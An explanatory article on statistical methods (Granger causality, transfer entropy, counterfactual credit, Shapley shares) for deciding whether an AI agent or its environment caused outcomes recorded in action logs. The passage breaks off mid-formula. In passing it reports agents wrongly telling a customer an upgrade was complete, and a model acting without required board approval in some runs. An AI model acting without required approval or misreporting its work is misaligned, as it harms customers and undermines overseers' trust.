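# Can Granger causality and transfer entropy tell an AI agent's effects from those of its environment?

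## The agent, its environment and the action log

Granger causality and transfer entropy are statistical methods used to look for causes in records of how quantities change over time. Economists and neuroscientists use them where experiments are difficult, for instance on national economies and living brains. AI agents leave similar records. An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, today often a language model with access to software tools. The programs around it keep an action log, a time-ordered record of its inputs, its actions and their results. When a task goes wrong, someone may have to use that log to decide whether the agent or its environment was responsible. The environment is everything outside the agent that affects what it observes and how its task turns out, including the code of the tools.

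An airline booking shows how hard the decision can be. In *τ-BENCH*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) tested a language model as a customer-service agent. The airline part has 50 tasks. The agent gets a rulebook and 13 tools for reading and changing a database of flights and reservations, and a second language model plays the customer. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) checked the tasks by hand and found one with a broken tool, a cabin upgrade that changes only the price.

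In a run with that fault, a customer might ask to move from economy to business class. The agent looks up the reservation, quotes the difference, gets the customer's agreement and calls the upgrade tool. The tool returns the reservation with the new price and no error message, but the cabin is still listed as "economy". The agent replies that the upgrade is complete, although the customer has paid for business class and still has an economy seat.

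The tool failed, but the agent's input contained evidence of the failure that a careful person would have caught. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured how often agents miss such evidence, using 1,920 trials on six models (none of them among today's strongest). Most trials had a fault planted in a tool. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded, so some of the 58.8% is probably not real detection.

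A cabin upgrade can also fail when every tool works. In a run that *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) analyses, the agent mistakenly offers to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the rulebook requires one cabin class for the whole reservation. The failure can also stem from an ambiguous rulebook. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a task in which customers may not change basic economy flights but may upgrade their cabin, and the rules leave open whether an upgraded ticket still counts as basic economy. GPT-5 upgraded the cabin first so that it could then change the date, which the benchmark counts as an error.

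### The loop and what a log keeps of it

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes the interaction as four repeating steps. The world moves to a new state that depends on its previous state and the agent's last action. The world then produces an observation. The agent updates its memory with that observation, then chooses its next action based on its memory. Any of these steps may involve chance. The agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does from what it has seen.

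Their own agents play small grid-shaped games, collecting reward pills and avoiding lava. Because the game runs entirely in a simulator, the log can be complete. At each step it holds the observation, the action, the hidden state of the world and the agent's memory state, plus the random seed from which the program derives every chance event. Fixing the seed makes the run deterministic, so an analyst can also change something at any step and replay the run from there.

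A language-model agent's log is longer and less complete. Kirgis and colleagues divide it into inputs (instructions, tool descriptions, system prompts), execution (the model's text, its tool calls, the results and error messages) and outputs (the final submission and its grade). The log usually lacks the state of the world. In the airline test, the agent sees only what the tools return from the database. The log may also lack the seed. Kraishan had to treat repeated runs as independent samples because the model provider's sampling was not seeded. To know what the agent was responding to, an analyst needs its context, meaning everything it had as input when it chose an action. That can also be hard to reconstruct, since the benchmark, the model's provider and the scaffold (the prompts and control software around the model) each contribute a part.

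### Causes, interventions and information

In *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*, Yuan and Shou use a definition of cause that most experimental scientists would accept. X causes Y if changing X from outside can change Y. A causal graph draws each variable as a node, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. For the upgrade, arrows run from the customer's request to the tool call, and from both the tool call and the tool's code to the cabin recorded in the database. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to the value x from outside, which removes the arrows into X but not those out of it.

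Watching an agent and intervening on its environment can give very different answers about what guides its behavior. Déletang and colleagues put two agents in a T-shaped maze with a pill at the end of one arm. The floor was grass or sand, and the floor type always matched the side the pill was on. Both agents went to the pill in about 99% of runs. The researchers then placed the pill independently of the floor type. Agent B still found it 99.6% of the time. Agent A had learned to follow the floor, so it performed at about chance, going left for 53.6% of left-hand pills and right for 47.3% of right-hand ones.

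This is confounding: an association between two variables that arises because something else influences both, here whatever tied the floor to the pill. Write T for the agent's turn, R for the pill's side and F for the floor. The two quantities are

P(T | R) = Σ P(T | F, R) · P(F | R)

P(T | do(R)) = Σ P(T | F, R) · P(F)

with both sums running over the floor types. The only difference is the weight on each floor. Watched runs weight the floors by how often they accompany a left-hand pill, and one of them never does. The second formula needs to know what the agent does in that missing combination, and no quantity of watched runs contains it. The researchers had to create it.

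The maze example concerns the causes of an action, but confounding is just as much of a problem when estimating an action's effects. Suppose an airline agent gives vouchers mainly to angry customers, who cancel more often than others. Vouchers and cancellations will then be positively correlated in the log, even if each voucher makes a cancellation slightly less likely.

Two variables are independent if learning one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if this holds once the third is known. If vouchers had no effect, equally angry customers would cancel as often with vouchers as without them. Yuan and Shou cite a widely accepted principle that when two variables are dependent, one causes the other or both have a common cause. Biased selection of the data can violate this principle. Inferring from independence that there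 is no causal connection requires a further assumption, called faithfulness, that causally connected variables are also statistically dependent.

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable whose values have probabilities p, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47. Mutual information is the average drop in the entropy of one variable on learning another, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. In the maze, with the pill equally likely to be on either side, agent A's percentages give about 0.93 bits of mutual information between the pill's side and the agent's turn in the watched runs. When the researchers place the pill themselves, the mutual information is below 0.0001 bits. Mutual information measures association, so confounding inflates it as readily as it inflates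 a correlation. Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y | Z), is the information X gives about Y when Z is already known. Transfer entropy is a conditional mutual information, and Granger causality is a closely related measure based on prediction.

### A loop in two equations

With real agents nobody knows the right answer in advance, which makes them a poor place to learn how a method behaves. A much simpler loop does have a known answer:

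y(t+1) = a·y(t) + c·x(t) + u(t+1)

x(t) = g·y(t) + e(t)

In this example, an agent keeps a website fast by renting server capacity, making one decision a minute. The outcome y is how far the response time is above its target, and the action x is the capacity rented beyond the usual amount. The coefficient a is the share of a delay that carries over to the next minute by itself, c is the action's effect, which is negative here because capacity shortens delays, and g is the agent's response to what it sees. The term e is the randomness in the agent's choices, meaning capacity it rents or drops for reasons unrelated to the delay, and u is the environment's noise, such as a surge of visitors. Both e and u average zero, and each draw is independent of all the others. The coefficients are fixed, and nothing outside the equations affects both x and y. Real logs can violate any of these conditions.

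The causal graph has arrows from y(t) to x(t), from x(t) to y(t+1), and directly from y(t) to y(t+1). The current delay is therefore a common cause of the action and of the next delay. Some numbers show how much this matters. Let a = 0.9, c = −0.5 and g = 1, and let e and u each have a variance of 1. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

y(t+1) = (a + c·g)·y(t) + c·e(t) + u(t+1)

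so in this case 0.4 of a delay survives each minute. The variance of y settles at (0.25 + 1)/(1 − 0.16), about 1.49, and that of x at about 2.49. An analyst who fits a straight line to the next delay against the capacity rented will find a slope of

c + a·g·Var(y)/Var(x) = −0.5 + 0.9 × 1.49/2.49 ≈ +0.04

Extra capacity seems to do nothing, or very slight harm, because the agent rents capacity when the site is slow, and slow minutes tend to follow slow minutes. The true effect is −0.5, and an intervention that set x by hand would reveal it.

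In this loop, the log contains enough information to correct the slope. Among minutes with the same y(t), x(t) varies only because of e(t), so the slope across those minutes is the correct −0.5. The agent's random choices act as an unplanned experiment, provided there are enough of them and the log includes y(t).

### When a run has only one outcome

The server agent gets a new value of y every minute, but the airline agent gets only one, at the end of the conversation. Yao and colleagues compute it as a reward of 0 or 1 by checking whether the final database is identical to the correct one and whether the agent's messages contained the required information. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) similarly formalises a run as a sequence of states and actions with a single indicator of failure. A run of thirty actions therefore gives thirty values of x but only one of y, so there is no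 series to fit the first equation to.

The single value can also mislead. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes an airline run in which the right result was an unchanged reservation. The agent wrongly offered a mixed-cabin upgrade and later promised changes that the customer accepted. The conversation ended before the agent called any tool, so the reservation stayed unchanged and the agent received full marks.

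One solution is to pool many runs and treat each as a single observation. This is necessary if the outcome of interest is the final grade, because agents vary so much from one run to the next. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models a total of 2,128 times on simulated office systems and checked the databases for irreversible damage. One task required the agent to stop and wait for a board's approval, and Claude Opus 4.6 went ahead without it in 5 of 32 runs. No model caused damage in every run of any task. Among 13 combinations of model and task that led to some damage during development of the test, a single run would have shown no damage 80% of the time.

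Kraishan's trials bear directly on the broken upgrade tool. Two runs of the same model on the same task, with no fault planted, ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a silently corrupted value the agreement with a fault-free run was 60.4%, which is within ordinary variation, and only the removal of a tool lowered it clearly, to 39.9%. A bad ending after a quiet tool fault is thus weak evidence that the fault made the difference. (The planted faults corrupted what the agent read and left the database correct. The upgrade tool corrupts the database, so there the case against the tool is stronger.)

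Pooling runs has its own difficulties. Hard tasks tend to need more actions and to fail more often, so task difficulty confounds the relationship between the two unless the analyst compares runs of the same task. The grades may also be wrong, so that some recorded failures are due to neither the agent nor its tools. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. When they excluded those tasks, the average share of tasks that agents passed five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. An association can also result from the grading method. In a regression over 297 airline runs by Claude Sonnet 4, Cuadron and colleagues found that each mismatch with the reference solution in the number of database-changing actions multiplied the odds of success by 0.04, compared with 0.81 for read-only actions. Much of that gap is expected when the grading itself compares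 databases.

The other option is to choose an intermediate outcome that has a value at every step. After each tool call, one could compute the share of database fields that already match the desired final state, a measure Kraishan uses only at the end of a run. The resulting series would be rather flat, since Cuadron and colleagues found that only 14 to 18% of an agent's steps change anything in the environment. Using an intermediate outcome also changes the question, because an action that improves the intermediate score does not necessarily make final success more likely.

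Suppose the analyst has chosen an outcome and has enough data. Can a log of what the agent saw and did, recorded without any intervention, show how much of that outcome was due to the agent's actions and how much to its environment?

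## What it means to attribute an outcome to an agent

"The agent caused it" can mean that one action changed how this particular run ended. It can mean that actions of this kind change outcomes on average. It can also mean that the agent's whole policy does better or worse than some other policy would have done. Each of these claims compares two interventions, but the pairs differ and so does the evidence they need. (None of them implies that the agent was aiming at the outcome, which is a separate question about goals.)

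A small game illustrates the differences. An agent chooses between two doors, picking each half the time. Door A wins with probability 0.8 and door B with probability 0.2. A win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, so the agent's expected score is 0.5.

The average claim compares the two actions. With Y for the score,

E[Y | do(A)] − E[Y | do(B)] = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6

An analyst could establish this by assigning doors at random and counting wins. In a longer task, the analyst would also hold the agent's context fixed in both terms. An ordinary log is enough if it includes that context and the agent's choices still vary at random when the context is the same, as the server agent's did.

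The policy claim compares two complete ways of behaving. For an agent that always picks A, against one that picks at random,

E[Y | do(always A)] − E[Y | do(random)] = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3

The most direct evidence comes from running both policies many times on the same tasks and comparing their average scores, which does not require examining individual actions.

For the single-case claim, write u for everything that chance contributed to the run. The comparison is then

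Y(A, u) − Y(B, u)

with the same u in both terms. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish asking what would happen if the agent did something from asking what would have happened if it had. The average and policy claims are of the former kind, and the single-case claim is of the latter, which is called a counterfactual.

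One of these claims can be true of an outcome when another is false. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) describes two people who each pick lottery numbers, one of whom wins a million dollars. Given that draw, almost any other numbers would have lost, so the winner's choice decided the outcome in this run. But the choice had no effect on average, because every set of numbers has the same chance of winning, and for the same reason no policy for picking numbers beats another. Similarly, if another model skipped the board's approval in Khurdi's tests as often as Claude Opus 4.6 did, the two policies would not differ on that measure, but the agent's action would still have broken the rule in each run where it happened.

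### Would the other door have won?

Suppose the agent chose door A and lost. Whether B would have won depends on how the game produces its results, which can't be determined from the win rates of 80% for A and 20% for B. If each door has its own independent draw, B would have won with probability 20%. If the game hides one prize behind one of the two doors, B wins whenever A loses, so the probability is 100%. If the game draws a single number between 0 and 1, with A winning below 0.8 and B winning below 0.2, then A's loss means the number was at least 0.8, so B would have lost too and the probability is 0%.

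All three versions have the same win rate for each door, so the analyst can't distinguish them with any number of runs, even by assigning the doors at random. Access to the mechanism would let the analyst distinguish them, for example by replaying a run with the same random seed and the other door.

Mesnard and colleagues set out the standard procedure for a counterfactual. Infer from the run what chance must have contributed, change the action, and work out the new outcome with chance held as it was. The inference needs a model of how chance enters, and as they point out, several models can fit the same data. Researchers therefore have to assume one:

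- Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, assume "noise monotonicity". Roughly, luck that is good for one action cannot be bad for another. With a win ranked above a loss, this gives the single-number version of the door game and the answer 0%.
- Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, assume that the chance events following different actions are independent. This gives separate draws and the answer 20%.

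Both assumptions are compatible with any win rates, so data from the runs could never disprove them. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that assumptions of this sort often fail in practice, and suggest reporting bounds instead of a single figure. In the door game the bounds would be 0% and 100%, so they would not narrow the answer.

The problem disappears when an action has the same effect however chance events turn out. In the server equations, the noise is added to the delay, so an extra unit of capacity always reduces the next minute's delay by 0.5, and the average effect is also the effect in each single case. Li and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a coin U is 0 or 1, the action X is 0 or 1, and the score is 100U + X. Nearly all the variation in the score comes from the coin, but with the coin's result held fixed, choosing X = 1 instead of X = 0 always adds exactly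 1. Their simulation method redraws chance events once the action differs from the recorded one, so it would give this constant effect only if the recorded state included the coin's result.

### Skill, luck and the agent's own average

Pan and Schölkopf avoid single-case counterfactuals by working with expected scores. They treat the environment's randomness as the moves of an imaginary second agent, "nature", whose policy is the environment's probabilities. After each of the agent's actions, nature picks the next state.

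Let V be the expected score from the current state if the agent follows its usual policy. When the agent acts, the expectation changes, and the size of that change is the action's skill. (Reinforcement learning calls it the advantage.) When nature moves, the expectation changes again, and that change is luck. Along a run each new expectation cancels the previous one, which leaves

score = V at the start + sum of skill + sum of luck

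Their full version also discounts later rewards. In the door game, with the agent picking at random, there are four possible runs:

| Run | Probability | Expected score | Skill | Luck | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses A, wins | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | 1 |
| Chooses A, loses | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Chooses B, wins | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 | 1 |
| Chooses B, loses | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |

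An agent that chooses A and loses made a good choice and had bad luck, which matches ordinary judgement. But the +0.3 is an average that compares choosing A with what this agent usually does, and it is the same whether or not B would have won.

One can also estimate the decomposition from a log. Pan and Schölkopf prove that a suitable regression recovers expected score, skill and luck, even when a different, unknown policy produced the data. However, the log must contain the full state, and every possible transition must have some chance of appearing in it. A language-model agent's log will rarely meet either condition.

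An agent that always picks A has an expected score of 0.8. Its action never changes that expectation, so its skill is 0 in every run. When it wins, the formula gives 0.8 expected score, 0 skill and 0.2 luck. This is the best possible agent for the game, yet the random agent gets a higher skill score, +0.3, whenever it chooses A.

An agent's skill always averages zero over its own choices because it is measured against the agent's own average. Giving the always-A agent credit therefore requires comparing it with a different agent. Its skill is +0.3 against the random agent and +0.6 against an agent that always picks B. The policy claim also follows from the equation. A new policy's expected score equals the comparison policy's expected score plus the new policy's average total skill, measured against the comparison policy. With the random agent as the comparison, this gives 0.8 = 0.5 + 0.3.

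The same thing happens with faults in the environment. If an agent that never rereads the reservation uses the airline's broken upgrade tool, every upgrade fails. The expected score and the skill are both 0, and the luck is also 0 because a tool that always fails produces no surprises. The decomposition attributes the failure to neither the agent nor the tool. An analyst who wants to attribute it to the agent needs to compare that agent with one that rereads the reservation and notices the word "economy", while attributing it to the tool requires a comparison with a tool that works.

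Li and colleagues show how much the choice of comparison can change which actions get credit for an outcome in a single run. Their agent takes 13 steps across a small grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They replaced its actions with those of a comparison agent, in many combinations, and credited each action with the average difference it made. When the comparison agent acted at random, the credit was spread almost evenly, because every step had to be right. When it headed straight for the goal and ignored walls, the steps after the door earned about zero, since the comparison agent would have taken them anyway. Picking up the key, opening the door and the moves that led there shared the credit equally.

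The right comparison depends on why someone is asking. A developer deciding whether to release a new model will want to compare it with the previous one. For an airline deciding whether to compensate a customer, a careful human employee following the rulebook seems a more relevant comparison. Comparing the agent with its own usual behaviour is convenient because it needs no second agent, but it fails to count any mistake the agent makes every time.

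### When luck swamps skill

Even with a sensible comparison, an action's effect may be tiny compared with everything else that affects the score. Mesnard and colleagues built a game to study this. In the first room, the agent can pick up a key, which earns nothing at the time. In the second, it can collect ten apples. In the third, it can open a door for a reward of 1, but only if it has the key. In the hard version, each apple is worth either 1 or 10, drawn at random and fixed for the whole run.

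An agent that collects every apple but never takes the key scores 10 or 100 with equal probability, depending on the apples' value, so its expected score is 55. A common way to estimate the credit for an action is to subtract this expectation from the final score, but the result includes all later luck as well as the action's effect. If the agent does take the key and open the door, the estimate is 101 − 55 = +46 when the apples are valuable and 11 − 55 = −44 when they are not. Without the key, the estimates are +45 and −45. Taking the key therefore raises the estimate by 1, while the apples' value changes it by 90. An analyst who ignored the apples' value would need about 16,000 runs with the key and as many without it for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

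The remedy is to use hindsight and subtract the apples' value, which is known once the run is over and which the agent did not influence. Subtracting 100 in the lucky runs and 10 in the unlucky ones leaves a credit of exactly 1 with the key and 0 without it. A standard learning method needed around 3 billion training steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door, whereas agents using the researchers' hindsight method learned to do it quickly and consistently. The standard method also solved the game perfectly when every apple was worth 1, so its difficulty came from the luck in the apples' value.

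Hindsight information is safe to use only if the action did not affect it. Formally, it must be independent of the agent's action, given what the agent knew when it acted. Otherwise the calculation subtracts part of the agent's own effect as if it were luck. Mesnard and colleagues' method learns what hindsight information to use from the whole run, with a penalty if a second network can predict the action from that information. In a simpler task with almost no noise, the learned information still revealed a little about the action, and performance suffered.

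An analyst reading a log can apply the same idea by hand. They can use whether the upgrade tool was broken, since nothing the agent did could have broken it. They can also use a customer's anger at the start of the conversation, but not the customer's anger at the end, which the agent may have caused. Mesnard and colleagues prove that if the condition and faithfulness both hold, the expected score for a different action under the same luck equals the average score over runs with that action, the same context and the same luck. This is about as close as a log can get to an answer about a single case, and it depends on the log having recorded the luck.

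### Outcomes that needed both

In the failed cabin upgrade, the tool was broken and the agent didn't check. Suppose either a working tool or a careful agent would have prevented the customer's loss. Then the tool's effect is the whole loss, and so is the agent's. Both claims are true, even though the two effects add up to twice the actual loss.

The usual way to get shares that add up to the total is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. Suppose a loss occurs only when a tool is broken and an agent is careless, and these faults appear one at a time. If the tool breaks first, the loss occurs when the agent becomes careless, so the agent gets the whole loss. In the other order, the tool gets it. The Shapley value averages over the possible orders and gives each of them half. It is the only rule under which shares sum to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, those who contribute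 nothing get nothing, and each share depends only on the contributor's own marginal contributions and rises with them.

Those requirements are reasonable, but the resulting half depends on how the analyst counts the faults and doesn't measure anything in the booking system. If the analyst lists the missing error message as a separate fault, and the loss needed all three faults, the agent's share drops to a third even though its behaviour is the same.

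The problem also affects shares of variation over many runs. Cloud and Laber (2020) treat chance as a player in *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games* and calculate how much of the variance in a game's outcome comes from one player's choices alone. For the door game with separate draws, the total variance is 0.25. The random agent's choices alone account for 0.09 and the draws alone for 0.08. The remaining 0.08 comes from the two in combination, because the agent's choice of door determines which draw matters. The agent's share is 36% if it gets none of the combined part, 52% if the two split it evenly, as the Shapley value does, and 68% if it gets all of it. Pan and Schölkopf's luck includes the whole combined part only because nature moves last.

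The combined part can account for all of the variance. Cloud and Laber describe rock-paper-scissors against a chance player, with the human player choosing at random. Whatever chance plays, the expected result is a draw, so chance by itself explains none of the variance, although to the player it seems to decide the whole game. They also analysed about 150,000 hands of poker against the program DeepStack and found that the cards alone typically explained between 0% and 2% of the variance in a player's profit per hand. This means that the deal rarely favours one side by much when averaged over the ways the players might play the hand, not that the cards hardly matter. Likewise, a small percentage for an AI agent would not by itself show that the agent hardly matters.

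An action can also affect an outcome through other agents. Triantafyllou and colleagues study a simulated hospital in which an AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician can override it. In one failed run, the clinician followed the AI's advice at step 10 and used mechanical ventilation. The researchers estimate that vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, would have had an 82% chance of leading to success.

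To divide up this effect, the researchers first keep the original treatment at step 10 but have the AI and the clinician take the later actions they would have taken if it had been changed. That alone brings the chance of success to about 37%. Changing the treatment as well adds the other 45 points, which they attribute to the patient's condition. About 46% of the effect therefore passes through the agents' later decisions and 54% through the environment. The order matters here too. In a separate grid-world experiment, the researchers also measured the effect of changing an action first while holding later actions fixed, and this effect and the agents' effect did not add up to the total.

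Dividing the agents' part between the clinician and the AI raises the same difficulty. Across 8,728 alternative actions that would each have had a large effect, the sum of the clinician's and the AI's separate effects differed from their joint effect by up to 95%, so the researchers used Shapley shares. They suggest these shares could refine judgements of blame. A clinician who has never worked with this AI can foresee what a drug does to a patient, but perhaps not how the AI will respond. If the part of the effect that runs through the AI's responses is left out, the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10. That figure depends on noise monotonicity, the order of the split and a view about what the clinician should have foreseen.

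## Granger causality and transfer entropy

Granger causality and transfer entropy are averages over a whole record, so they are mainly evidence about the average claim and don't directly test the single-case or policy claims.

Both rest on prediction. X Granger-causes Y if X's past improves the prediction of Y beyond what Y's own past allows. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, credit the idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener and its formulation as linear regression to the economist Clive Granger. For the agent that rents server capacity, an analyst would fit two regressions:

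y(t+1) = k₁ + b₁·y(t) + r₁(t+1)

y(t+1) = k₂ + b₂·y(t) + d·x(t) + r₂(t+1)

The first predicts the next delay from the current delay alone. The second also uses the capacity x that the agent rented. The letters k, b and d stand for fitted coefficients, and r₁ and r₂ are the prediction errors. The Granger value is the log ratio of the error variances:

F(x → y) = ln [ Var(r₁) / Var(r₂) ]

An extra variable can't make a least-squares fit worse, so F is never negative, and it is zero when the capacity doesn't improve the fit. The formula stays the same when the regressions use several past values of each variable. Any other recorded variable that might matter goes into both regressions.

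With the coefficients used before (a = 0.9, c = −0.5, g = 1), the first regression leaves an error of c·e(t) + u(t+1), with variance 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The second leaves only u(t+1), with variance 1, so F is ln 1.25, or about 0.22. Unlike the simple slope of +0.04, the Granger comparison detects the agent's effect, because both regressions include the current delay. In the other direction, predicting the next minute's capacity from earlier capacity leaves an error variance of about 2.48. Adding the delays lowers it to 2, so F is again about 0.22. Both results are correct, since the agent and the delay affect each other.

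F doesn't show whether capacity shortens or lengthens delays, because its value of 0.22 comes from c², which is the same whether c is positive or negative. The coefficient d does show the direction, and in this loop it estimates the true effect of −0.5. An analyst who trusts the regression enough to report F should probably report d first.

### From prediction errors to bits

Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced transfer entropy in 2000 to fix a weakness of mutual information. Mutual information between one series and a delayed copy of another mixes information that passes between them with information they share through a common history. Transfer entropy is the drop in uncertainty about Y's next value when X's past is added to Y's own past:

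T(X → Y) = H(Y next | Y past) − H(Y next | Y past, X past)

Transfer entropy from X to Y is the conditional mutual information I(Y next ; X past | Y past). Schreiber applied it to the heart rate and breathing rate of a sleeping patient with apnoea. Delayed mutual information was almost the same in both directions, but transfer entropy was larger from heart to breath over a wide range of measurement scales. Schreiber added that both signals could instead be responding to a common external trigger.

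Barnett, Barrett and Seth proved that the two measures are equivalent for Gaussian variables, whose joint distribution is a multidimensional bell curve. The entropy of a Gaussian variable is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant. Transfer entropy is the difference between two such entropies, so the constants cancel, leaving half the log ratio of the error variances, or T = F/2. The server agent's transfer entropy is therefore about 0.11 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 0.16 bits.

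Transfer entropy therefore adds nothing to Granger causality for Gaussian data, even though people often recommend it for its sensitivity to nonlinear effects. It becomes useful when the data are categorical. A language-model agent's actions are mostly categorical (searching, upgrading a cabin, writing to the customer), and a linear regression has no natural way to treat them as numbers.

Directed information is the corresponding total for a whole run. Suppose each step has an action X followed by an outcome Y. Over n steps,

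I(X → Y) = Σ I(X₁ … Xₜ ; Yₜ | Y₁ … Yₜ₋₁)

with the sum running from t = 1 to n. An hour of the server agent's decisions comes to about 60 × 0.16, or 9.7 bits. Because the sum treats each step separately, it suits runs that have a beginning and an end, provided there are enough of them to estimate the probabilities at each step. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, call it "essentially a sum of transfer entropies" and conclude that it has the same flaws. (This is Nix Barnett, not the Lionel Barnett of the Gaussian proof.)

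### Running the test on a log

The analyst first has to turn the log into series with one value per step. This is easy for the server agent. For the airline agent, X might be whether a tool call tried to change the database, and Y might be whether the database moved closer to the correct final state. Other recorded variables that could affect both X and Y, such as the type of request, go into the conditioning set.

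Analysts also have to choose how many past values, or lags, to include. Including too few of Y's own lags can make X seem to predict something that Y's earlier values would have predicted, while including too many leaves too little data to estimate everything. In a regression, each lag adds one coefficient per variable, and analysts usually choose the number of lags with a criterion that weighs better fit against extra coefficients. With categorical variables, the number of quantities to estimate grows much faster. Sixteen past values of a variable that is either on or off have 65,536 possible combinations, and a log of a thousand steps can contain at most a thousand of them.

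Granger causality is straightforward to estimate, but transfer entropy is hard. Barnett, Barrett and Seth warn that the obvious approach to estimating transfer entropy, dividing the data into bins and counting, often fails to converge to the right answer. Better methods estimate probabilities from nearby data points, but they rely on their own assumptions.

The last step is to ask whether the value could be due to chance, because an estimate from a finite log will usually be a little above zero even if the agent has no effect. For Granger causality with one added coefficient, the number of observations times F follows a known distribution when the true value is zero, and exceeds 3.84 in only 5% of cases. A 200-minute log of the server agent would typically give about 200 × 0.22, or 45. Transfer entropy has no equally general formula, so analysts usually make their own comparison with a surrogate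 test:

1. Compute the transfer entropy from the actions to the outcomes.
2. Shuffle the actions into a random order, which breaks any link with the outcomes, and compute it again.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times.
4. Count how often a shuffled log gives a value at least as large as the real one. Add one to this count and to the number of shuffles, and divide the first by the second.

The result is a p-value. Yuan and Shou note that with 19 surrogates, a real value larger than all of them gives p = 1/20 = 0.05.

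Shuffling assumes that every order of the values was equally likely, which is false when each value resembles the one before it. Yuan and Shou simulated pairs of unrelated populations and tested the correlation between them against shuffled data. The false positive rate should have been 5%, but it was between 30% and 92%. Another way to make surrogate data is to break a series into sine waves and shift each by a random amount, which preserves the resemblance between neighbouring values. This gave a false positive rate of 4% when the method's assumptions held, but it too fails when behaviour drifts.

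Shuffling the server agent's actions removes both their effect on the delay and the agent's response to the delay, so the surrogates represent a world where the two series are independent. The analyst needs surrogates in which the agent still responds to the delay but its actions have no effect on it. Yuan and Shou stress that this is a different hypothesis and point to newer procedures for testing it. One approach is to swap actions only between minutes with nearly the same delay, which preserves the agent's response and breaks only the link between its actions and the next minute's delay.

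Researchers studying agents can usually run the agent again, whereas ecologists often have a single record of a single lake. With 20 or so independent runs, researchers can compare actions and outcomes from the same run with actions from one run and outcomes from another, without generating surrogate data. The mismatched pairs still represent full independence, so the problem with the agent's response remains.

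### A switch and a lamp

In a simple example, someone tosses a fair coin at every step to set a switch to on or off, and a lamp takes the switch's position one step later. The lamp's own past doesn't help predict its next state, so the uncertainty about that state is 1 bit. Knowing the switch's position reduces the uncertainty to 0. The transfer entropy from switch to lamp is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and in the other direction it is 0.

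Now suppose the lamp also depends on a second fair coin, which the log doesn't record. The lamp comes on if exactly one of the switch and the coin is "on" (an exclusive-or). Knowing the switch's position doesn't help predict whether the lamp will light, because the coin makes both results equally likely. The transfer entropy is therefore 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If the log also records the coin and the analyst conditions on it, the switch's position determines whether the lamp lights, and the transfer entropy is 1 bit.

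The lamp works the same way in both calculations, and in every step, moving the switch would have changed whether it was lit. The result of 0 bits is still correct in one sense, because the switch's average effect is zero while the coin varies freely. Even an experiment that assigned switch positions at random would find the lamp lit half the time in either position. To find the effect, the experimenter has to record the coin or hold it fixed, for instance by replaying a step with the coin unchanged and the switch moved.

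Software has many exclusive-or rules. Suppose an agent has a tool that toggles a customer's notifications, and the log doesn't show whether they were on beforehand. If half the customers had them on, knowing whether the agent used the tool gives no information about whether they are on afterwards. If the log does show the earlier setting, that setting and the agent's use of the tool together give 1 bit of information about the later setting.

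James and colleagues object to describing transfer entropy as information that travels from one variable to another. Their first example works like a button that toggles a lamp. The lamp's next state is the exclusive-or of its current state and a random button press. The transfer entropy from button to lamp is 1 bit, but knowing the button press alone doesn't help predict the lamp's next state. If the analyst starts with the button and then adds the lamp's past, the lamp's past provides the whole bit. The information comes from knowing both together, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

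The reason is that conditioning on a variable doesn't subtract its influence. When two sources predict an outcome, the information they provide can be redundant (available from either), unique to one source, or synergistic (available only from both together). Conditioning on the second source removes the redundant part and adds the synergistic part, so transfer entropy equals the first source's unique information plus the synergistic information. James and colleagues would reserve the word "flow" for the unique part, but in 2015 there was no generally accepted way to measure it.

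The critics accept transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty, and their criticism leaves some uses intact. In the toggle example, 1 bit is good evidence that pressing the button matters, but it doesn't show how much of the result is due to the button. If the log of the exclusive-or lamp includes the coin, transfer entropy assigns 1 bit to the switch and 1 bit to the coin, though the lamp has only 1 bit of uncertainty to explain. This is the same double counting as with the broken upgrade tool and the careless agent.

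### Replacing observation by intervention

*Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) starts from how people track water in a river, by pouring in a dye that isn't normally there and seeing where it turns up. Similarly, the paper argues, one should track information by setting a variable from outside, so that its value neither depends on the rest of the system nor shares a cause with it.

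Their measure, information flow, asks how much the outcome B would reveal about an imposed value of A. In the calculation, an analyst holds some other variables S at imposed values s, imposes a value of A, and compares the resulting probabilities for B with their average over A's values:

I(A → B | do(S)) = Σ p(s) · p(a | do(s)) · p(b | do(a), do(s)) · log₂ [ p(b | do(a), do(s)) / p̄(b | do(s)) ]

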